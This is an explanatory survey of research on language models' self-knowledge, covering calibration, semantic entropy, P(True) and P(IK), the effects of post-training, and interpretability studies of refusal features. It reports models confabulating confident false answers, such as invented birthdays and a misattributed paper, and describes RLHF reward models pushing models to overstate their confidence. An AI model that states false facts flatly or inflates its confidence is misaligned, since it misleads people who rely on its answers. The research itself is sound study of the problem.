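# Whether language models know what they know: certainty, probability, truth and belief, and the effect of calibration training

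## What it means for a model to know that it knows

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model's answer can be right or wrong about the world, and the model can separately be right or wrong about whether it has the answer. Knowledge about one's own knowledge is called second-order knowledge. It matters in practice because models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and someone who asks about a drug dose or a court case often has only the answer to go by. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing whether models have a usable measure of their own reliability, whether that measure influences what they write, and whether training can improve it.

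In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Kalai is a researcher at OpenAI, known in his field but hardly outside it. The model answered on all three attempts, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Most of the literature calls such answers hallucinations, but a more exact word is confabulation, which means a confident, plausible and false answer where the model lacks the knowledge.

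All three responses gave a date without qualification. The model could also have attached a percentage ("15 June, 5% sure"), softened the claim ("I believe it is 15 June") or abstained ("I don't know"). These answers are claims about different things, and a model would need different abilities to get each of them right.

### Truth, belief, knowledge, probability, certainty

An answer about Kalai's birthday is true only if it gives the day he was born. "15 June" is false, however the model arrived at it and however sure it sounds. Part of the mathematical theory of hallucination does not use truth in this sense. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces something absent from Wikipedia, and an error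 copied from Wikipedia counts as a fact.

A person who believes that Kalai was born on 15 June will give the same date next week. Whether anything in a language model deserves the word "belief" is disputed, but experimenters can test for something weaker without settling the dispute. They can check whether the model gives the same date each time, gives it when the question is reworded, and relies on it when answering questions that depend on it, such as Kalai's star sign, which would be Gemini. DeepSeek-V3 failed the first test because it gave different dates when asked again. If it had said "I believe it is 15 June", it would have been wrong about having that belief as well as about the date.

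Now suppose one of the three dates had been right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, puts the chance of guessing a birthday correctly at 1 in 365. A lucky guess would be true, and the model might even repeat it, but few people would call it knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what turns a true belief into knowledge, but most require a good reason for the belief or a reliable connection to the fact. For a model, the natural candidate is that the answer comes from training text that contained the date. That is hard to check, so experimenters mostly measure whether the model answers correctly instead. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the fraction of repeated answers that are correct. This substitute works tolerably for birthdays, but luck is much easier to mistake for knowledge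 on true/false questions, where a random guess is right half the time.

A model can give an appropriate percentage without knowing the answer. With no information about Kalai, it could give his birthday as "15 June, 0.3%". Although the date is false, 0.3% is appropriate because a guessed date has about a 1/365 chance of being correct. A single answer can't refute a percentage other than 0 or 100, so researchers judge confidence (the estimated probability that a given answer is correct) over hundreds or thousands of questions.

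Certainty is at the top of that scale, but the word has two senses. One is the absence of doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives a stricter one, from the philosopher Jason Stanley, in which being epistemically certain of something means knowing it on evidence that gives the highest degree of justification. An output of "100%" is at most a sign of the absence of doubt, and it isn't evidence of how well justified the answer is.

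Unlike the other responses, "I don't know" makes a claim about the model rather than about Kalai, and that claim can be false. A model that abstains on Einstein's birthday but gives 14 March whenever someone presses it did have the answer. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish questions about the world (is this answer correct?) from questions about the model (can this model answer?). When a model judges its own answer, it is addressing a question about the world, because whether the answer is correct depends on a fact about Kalai.

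The flat date and the softened one also differ in how much responsibility the speaker takes on. A long tradition in philosophy treats asserting something as vouching for it. Charles Sanders Peirce held that the speaker becomes liable to penalties if the claim turns out false. Robert Brandom adds that the speaker has to defend the claim against fair challenges, and that hearers may build on it. Saying "I think" or "probably" lowers the speaker's commitment, and saying "I know" raises it. How much backing a flat statement needs may depend on the listener. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a host half remembers making a curry without cheese. That memory may be enough to tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese "There is no cheese in this curry", but not enough to tell a guest with a deadly allergy. A language model can't be held liable in this way, so the idea applies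 to it awkwardly. But readers do take a flat date as if someone had vouched for it, and much of the harm in a confabulated answer comes from that.

### From next words to probabilities

If a model is to give a percentage, the obvious place to get one is the set of probabilities it computes anyway.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "DEEPSEEK" comes apart as D/EEP/SEE/K in an example from Kalai and colleagues. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

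p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose a model giving Kalai's birthday assigns a probability of 0.05 to starting with "15", then 0.98 to the hyphen and 0.1 to "06". The answer "15-06" then has a probability of about 0.005, so running the same prompt again will very likely produce a different date.

Two stages of training produce the probabilities. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. OpenAI points out that no labels in that text mark statements as true or false. Models learn spelling and matching brackets well because these follow patterns that appear throughout the text. But a model can't infer a birthday that appears only once, in an obituary, from anything else in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026)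 say in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2025 paper, that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors at this stage, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Typically, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good responses and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes the kind that people or automatic checks score highly more likely. This turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also changes the model's probabilities, which then reflect what earns reward as well as what text is likely to come next.

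The 0.005 is the probability of those characters coming next, not the chance that Kalai was born on 15 June. The plainest problem with reading it as the chance that a claim is true is that the same claim can be worded in several ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model can be certain that Paris is the capital of France but uncertain whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital", so each sentence gets only a share of the probability. Length also distorts the figure. Each extra token multiplies it by another number below 1, so a long answer looks less probable than a short one with the same content. Averaging over the tokens often helps in practice, though Kuhn and colleagues note that it has little theoretical justification so far.

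Even a perfect sum over all wordings of a claim would give the probability that the text expresses the claim, not the probability that the claim is true. When most writers repeat a popular misconception, a good predictor of text predicts the misconception.

Multiple-choice questions remove part of the problem. If the model sees the options labeled with letters, a single token such as "B" stands for the whole answer, and no paraphrases compete with it. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the model sees the options before answering. Without them, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of one correct answer. In the multiple-choice format, token probability can serve as a measure of confidence, although the problem of misconceptions remains.

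### Four places to look for confidence

*Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts methods for estimating a model's confidence into four families, based on the signal they use: output probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, the confidence the model states in words, and its internal states. Output probabilities take almost no extra computation, since the model already produces them, but on free-form answers they have the weaknesses described above.

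Agreement among samples gets round the paraphrase problem. The idea is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers match. Kuhn and colleagues turned this into a measure, semantic entropy, with three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question; a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment decides.
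3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where c runs over the meanings.

Entropy measures spread. It is 0 when every answer lands in one group and grows as the probability scatters. Their worked example shows the difference it makes to count meanings and not wordings:

| Answers to "What is the capital of France?" | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
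|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The method depends on grouping answers correctly by meaning, so the researchers checked this step by hand on 300 generated answers. The automatic judgement was correct in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. When token probabilities are unavailable, entropy can be estimated by counting how many samples share each meaning. For example, three samples with three different birthdays give each meaning a share of one third and an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10, while three identical dates give an entropy of 0.

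The semantic entropy would be 0 even if the date were wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They define confabulations more narrowly than usual, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Semantic entropy detects this variation, but it misses a misconception learned from the training data, which the model repeats every time. It can also give false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, and the grouping step treated these as a disagreement.

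The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbal confidence is whatever the model states, as a number or in words such as "fairly sure". The model generates "90%" the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that mechanism forces the number to match the token probabilities, the agreement among samples or anything else. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that asking a post-trained model for a score, or for a ranked list of guesses with probabilities, can give better figures than its raw token probabilities do, but that the result varies with the wording of the prompt and that prompting alone does not reliably correct overconfidence.

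Finally, researchers can examine the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes between input and output. They record these numbers while the model answers questions with known answers, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from them whether the model answered correctly. A probe can pick up information that never appears in the model's text. However, training one requires access to the inside of the model and a supply of labelled examples, and the probe can fail on questions unlike those it learned from. Finding a signal with a probe also does not establish that the model uses it.

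### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence can be good in two ways, and a model can have either one without the other.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Kalai and colleagues borrow the standard illustration from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Similarly, a model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels of confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which zero is a perfect score. It is computed by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Kadavath and colleagues, for instance,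 use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so it depends only on the order of the confidences. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

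A model that gets 60 of 100 answers right and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Another model gives the same answers but assigns 90% to every right one and 80% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated. The answers at 90% are all right, a gap of 0.1, and the answers at 80% are all wrong, a gap of 0.8, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

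Most people should still prefer the badly calibrated model. A rule to abstain below 85% would remove all 40 errors and keep all 60 correct answers. Anyone with a set of marked answers could also relabel its 90% as 100% and its 80% as 0%, which would reduce the ECE to zero for as long as new questions resembled the old ones. Neither method can separate right answers from wrong ones for the model that outputs 60% every time. Some scores, such as the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, reward both this separation and calibration. Calibration matters most when a person has to act on the number, for example when weighing a 70% diagnosis against a risky treatment.

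Findings on calibration depend heavily on the model and its training. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2, three of the stronger models of the time, were well calibrated on question answering, and concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no". OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4, three years later, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

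Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation for the good calibration seen after pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. Suppose the texts to which a model gives high probability are in fact rarer than those probabilities imply. Scaling all of those probabilities down by a common factor would then reduce the penalty, and training tends to find such simple improvements. The argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which optimises something else. Even for pretraining, it covers calibration only at a single threshold, while ECE measures calibration across the whole range. It also concerns the probability of text, which for free-form answers is quite different from the probability of being right.

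Farquhar and colleagues compared how well several measures distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over wordings reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's final internal state reached only 0.687, so using internal states does not guarantee a better signal. The models dated from 2023 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The ranking may not hold today, because asking the model seemed to work better as models got larger.

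Whether a model "knows" that it is about to be wrong can also depend on whether one looks at its stated confidence or its hidden states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements on small post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, and these numbers separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Probes on the models' hidden states separated them with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions.

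## The 2022 tests of whether models can judge their own answers

In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the first large test of whether language models can assess their own claims. They used four models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Except in one quick experiment, these models had been trained only to predict the next word. The models first chose among given answers, then judged answers they had produced themselves, and finally predicted from a question alone whether they would get it right.

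### Multiple choice

The multiple-choice questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many research groups, and from four other sets, including MMLU (exam questions in dozens of school and professional subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Each prompt listed lettered options, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt contained five solved examples. Within BIG Bench, however, the models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were most accurate.

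The good results depended on the format. Calibration was poorer in BIG Bench's default layout, where the model has to write out the option it chooses. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt the results more. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Putting twenty examples in the prompt didn't help. Kadavath and colleagues point out that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires weighing the options against each other, whereas "none of the above" requires judging each one independently.

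They then asked for that independent judgement directly. The prompt showed one proposed answer, either the correct one or a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether it was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated in this format, though overconfident near the ends of the scale. So its trouble with "none of the above" probably didn't come from a general inability to judge a single answer.

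### P(True): judging a proposed answer

The true/false format also works on answers that the model wrote itself:

1. The model answers an open question, such as who was the first president of the United States.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, shows the answer as a proposal and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False.
3. The probability of "(A)" is P(True), the model's confidence that the proposed answer is correct.

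The researchers tested this on trivia questions (TriviaQA), missing words in stories (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school maths problems (GSM8k) and short programs (HumanEval). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but it still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding examples improved calibration but did little for AUROC. It seems the model could already tell good answers from bad and learned from the examples how to use the probability scale. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

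Models had more trouble judging their own answers than options written by people. Models of every size could also more easily sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its dividing line between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment that supports the overconfidence explanation. Post-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own output than when the user supplied it.

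Showing the model several of its own samples before asking it to judge one of them improved performance significantly on short-answer tasks and less on programs and worked maths solutions. In one example, the prompt asks for the third US president, lists five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington), and then asks whether James Monroe is correct. Some of the gain may come from the agreement among samples, which the prompt now shows. In this example, Jefferson appears twice and Monroe once.

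### P(IK): predicting success from the question

P(True) concerns a particular answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, estimated before it has written anything. The models could not do this without training, so the researchers built a training set for each model by sampling 30 of its answers to every question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model to predict these labels. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped it.

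These labels count lucky guesses as knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans gave the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) would be about 0.75.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. To see whether the skill carried over to other tasks, the team trained one version of the largest model on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. Neither was trained on GSM8k. The table gives AUROC and the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

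| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

In the arithmetic row, discrimination transferred better than calibration. After training on trivia alone, the model was very good at ranking sums it could do above those it couldn't, but its probabilities were off. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score was far worse than if it had always answered 50%. Broader training closed much of the gap, but on GSM8k it made a mostly underconfident model overconfident.

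P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions had included none. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On maths problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

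### What post-training does to confidence

Kadavath and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for post-trained models, which are the ones people mostly use. They ran a quick experiment on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting a single setting, the temperature T, largely corrected them on three different tests. The adjustment raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. They used T = 2.5, which turns a 99% to 1% split between two options into about 86% to 14%. The model had become generally overconfident, but its ranking of the options was still useful.

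OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the comparison on a much stronger model. On a subset of MMLU, the calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking a post-trained model to state a probability would work better than using the probabilities it assigns to its answers. They asked five models up to 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ (science exam questions). In the table, the first number is the calibration error of the model's estimated probability, and the second is the error when the model gave one answer and stated a probability for it.

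| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, often helped more. It reduced the error on SciQ to 0.065 for ChatGPT and 0.056 for GPT-4. Having the model reason step by step before giving its confidence did not help.

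Several of the companies did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues drew ten answers and used the share that agreed with the most common one. Their result therefore does not show that stated numbers beat token probabilities in general. The share is 100% whenever all ten answers match, and no temperature adjustment can lower a probability of 100%. Doubling the number of samples for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference, but twenty identical answers also give 100%. Stated numbers also improved mostly calibration. On a measure of how well confidence picks out the answers worth keeping, GPT-4's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.950 with sampled shares to 0.937 with a single stated number, and Claude 1's fell from 0.915 to 0.839.

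Leng, Huang and colleagues found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that RLHF also makes models overstate their confidence when they give it as a number. They traced this to the reward models, the programs that score answers during training, which favoured high stated confidence whether or not the answer was good.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms the earlier pattern. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports more than 650 evaluations in which the researchers grouped free-form answers by meaning. Calibration over meanings emerged from ordinary pretraining, so the 2022 finding extends beyond lettered options. Post-training or reasoning before answering could break this calibration. The paper's explanation is that calibration depends on whether the model can predict the spread of its answers before it starts writing.

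The kind of post-training also matters. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reduced the calibration error of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.163 to 0.034 by fine-tuning it on examples that included judgements of its own answers. Reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because the model got more answers right.

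Extreme confidence was still common in GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o's raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, compared with 45.7% for the smaller GPT-4o Mini. After a statistical correction, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on every benchmark tested. As with the temperature adjustment in 2022, the raw confidence scores were distorted but still contained much of the useful information. GPT-4o is far behind the strongest models of 2026, and the other models in these comparisons are small, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current systems.

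### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model that predicts its own successes may only have learned which kinds of question are hard. Obscure dates are hard for every model and capital cities are easy, so a predictor could do well on P(IK) without access to what this model has stored. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection themselves. Their experiments with articles and hints don't rule it out, because an outside observer would also expect a question to be easier when the answer is printed above it.

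They also ran a more direct test. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. P(IK) did reflect something specific to each model, but the difference was only about 6 percentage points.

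The researchers then trained each model to predict the other's successes. If P(IK) drew on information private to each model, a predictor of A's successes should have worked better when built from A than from B. There was almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.8633 when built from A and 0.8631 when built from B. For B's successes, the predictor built from B did better, scoring 0.8717 against 0.8460 for the one built from A.

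Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a similar comparison with much larger models and found little sign of private information. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from MMLU questions alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But accuracy is not very informative here, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about as well.

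Xiao and colleagues' other results are harder to dismiss. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, which could also explain much of P(True)'s success. A model needs knowledge of the subject to judge answers well, but it can do so without knowing anything about itself. Xiao and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to predict when Llama3.1-8B would be right. Training on the records of eight models gave an AUROC of 0.890, while training on Llama's record alone gave 0.857. If success depended mainly on private facts about Llama, the other models' records should have helped little.

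The best evidence on the other side comes from Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues' *Masked by Consensus* (2026). They trained probes on the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each model read a question. Some probes predicted whether that model would succeed, and others predicted whether a different model would. On full test sets, a model's own states predicted its success in maths no better than another model's states did. The same was true on factual questions for two of the three models.

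Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a signal in one model about its own success would usually predict the other's success too. They therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states then had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. There was still no advantage in maths.

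This split makes sense if the private signal comes from memory. Two models can differ in whether they have stored a particular fact, and the advantage on factual questions grew through successive layers of the network, as it would if the model were gradually retrieving something. But the advantage is small, and it appears on contested questions, where all the probes did considerably worse than on the full sets. Most of the information that predicts a model's success seems to be available from other models too. This is a reason not to treat good P(IK) scores as proof that a model knows what it knows, and it is why later experiments on abstention control for question difficulty.

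Models may have better private access to other things about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own choices helped predict its behaviour more than explanations written by other models did, even when those models were stronger. But those experiments were about what a model would do, and a model could predict its answer perfectly without knowing whether the answer is right.

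## How a model recognises that it cannot answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information on, it apologises and declines to answer. Two studies looked for differences in models' activations between known and unknown names, then changed those activations to test whether they affect the decision to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) mainly studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku.

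### Finding a feature and switching it on

At each layer and each token, the activations of the smallest Gemma 2 model form a list of 2,304 numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. The autoencoder is trained without labels for the features, so researchers work out what each one means afterwards from the texts on which it is active.

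Ferrando and colleagues searched ready-made dictionaries for features that track whether the model knows a name:

1. They asked the model about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.
2. For each feature, they took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names, or the reverse.
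3. They kept the features that did best on their worst category, so that a feature specific to films, say, would not qualify.

The best features were in the middle layers. A known-name feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name feature on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name feature might have been reacting to unlikely strings of words, so the researchers compared both features' activity with the probability of each token on ordinary text. The correlations were close to zero in all three models they tested. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma was active for only 53% of titles, so it missed almost half. The known-name feature was active for 6%.

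Researchers switch a feature on by adding its pattern to the activations while the model runs, and switch it off by subtracting the pattern or editing the weights so that no part of the network can produce it. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a more interpretable stand-in for Haiku, with 30 million features, and used it to graph which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt. They then tested the graph by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

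### From a name to a refusal

Haiku's features favour declining to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active when the assistant has too little information or disputes the premise of a question. Features that are active in any conversation between a human and an assistant directly activate this group, whatever the question is about. Haiku also treats names as unknown by default. A general feature for first names, together with the tokens of "Michael Batkin", activates "unknown name" features, which further favour declining.

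Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that promote naming a sport. For Batkin, the push to decline outweighs them. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" groups, so Haiku can answer "Basketball". On this account, Haiku declines unless it recognises something in the question, so it doesn't need to detect that a fact is missing.

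Ferrando and colleagues also found that certain attention heads in Gemma attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and these heads carry facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for a known name, and adding the known-name feature increased it. Steering with the unknown-name feature may therefore work partly by keeping the fact from reaching the end of the question.

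The table lists the main interventions. The Haiku results are from Lindsey and colleagues and the others from Ferrando and colleagues.

| Model and question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Michael Batkin | "Known answer" features up | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Haiku, Michael Jordan | "Known answer" features down | Sometimes responds with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
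| Haiku, Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" features up | Does not decline |
| Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions on unknown names | Unknown-name feature up | Declines almost 100% of the time |
| Gemma 2 2B, same questions | Known-name feature up | Declines slightly less often |
| Gemma 2 2B, same questions | Unknown-name feature removed from the weights | Declines much less often |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown-name feature up | Declines more often |
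| Llama 3.1 8B | Known-name feature up | No fall in declining |

The two studies support different halves of the mechanism. Familiarity with a name clearly makes Haiku less likely to decline, but it has only a slight effect in Gemma and none in Llama. An active signal for unknown names is strong in Gemma, but in Haiku it could not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The figure of almost 100% also applies to names the model already didn't know. Ferrando and colleagues give only one example of Gemma declining to answer about a known name, that of a famous basketball player. Lindsey and colleagues describe their results without giving rates.

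The changes were also very large. In Gemma, the added pattern was about twice the size of the activations it was added to. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered Berlin. At a strength of 400 it answered that it could find no information about him, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strengths well above normal and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Such large changes show that a feature can change the behaviour, but not that it normally does. Removing the feature from Gemma's weights is better evidence of its normal role, because it adds nothing artificial to the computation.

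The same signals had little effect on Gemma's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the 2-billion-parameter model favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature to questions about known names made "yes" less likely, but the researchers describe the effect as slight.

### A familiar name with no fact behind it

If recognising a name is enough to stop a model from declining to answer, the model should confabulate when it recognises the name but lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study.

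Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited these "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes this as a misfire in which the refusal is turned off and the model goes on to produce something plausible. A famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher. The invented birthdays for Adam Kalai could have the same cause, but the researchers in that experiment didn't examine the model's internals.

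Familiarity is a rough guide to whether a model has a particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether Haiku's mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the names involved. Another model could make much the same guess from the name, which fits the earlier results on P(IK).

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how often errors depend on a familiar name. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences and blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer. They classed an error as driven by associations with the name if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where he lived for many years. By this test, 1,406 errors were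 driven by the name and 7,381 were not. The split is rough because the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

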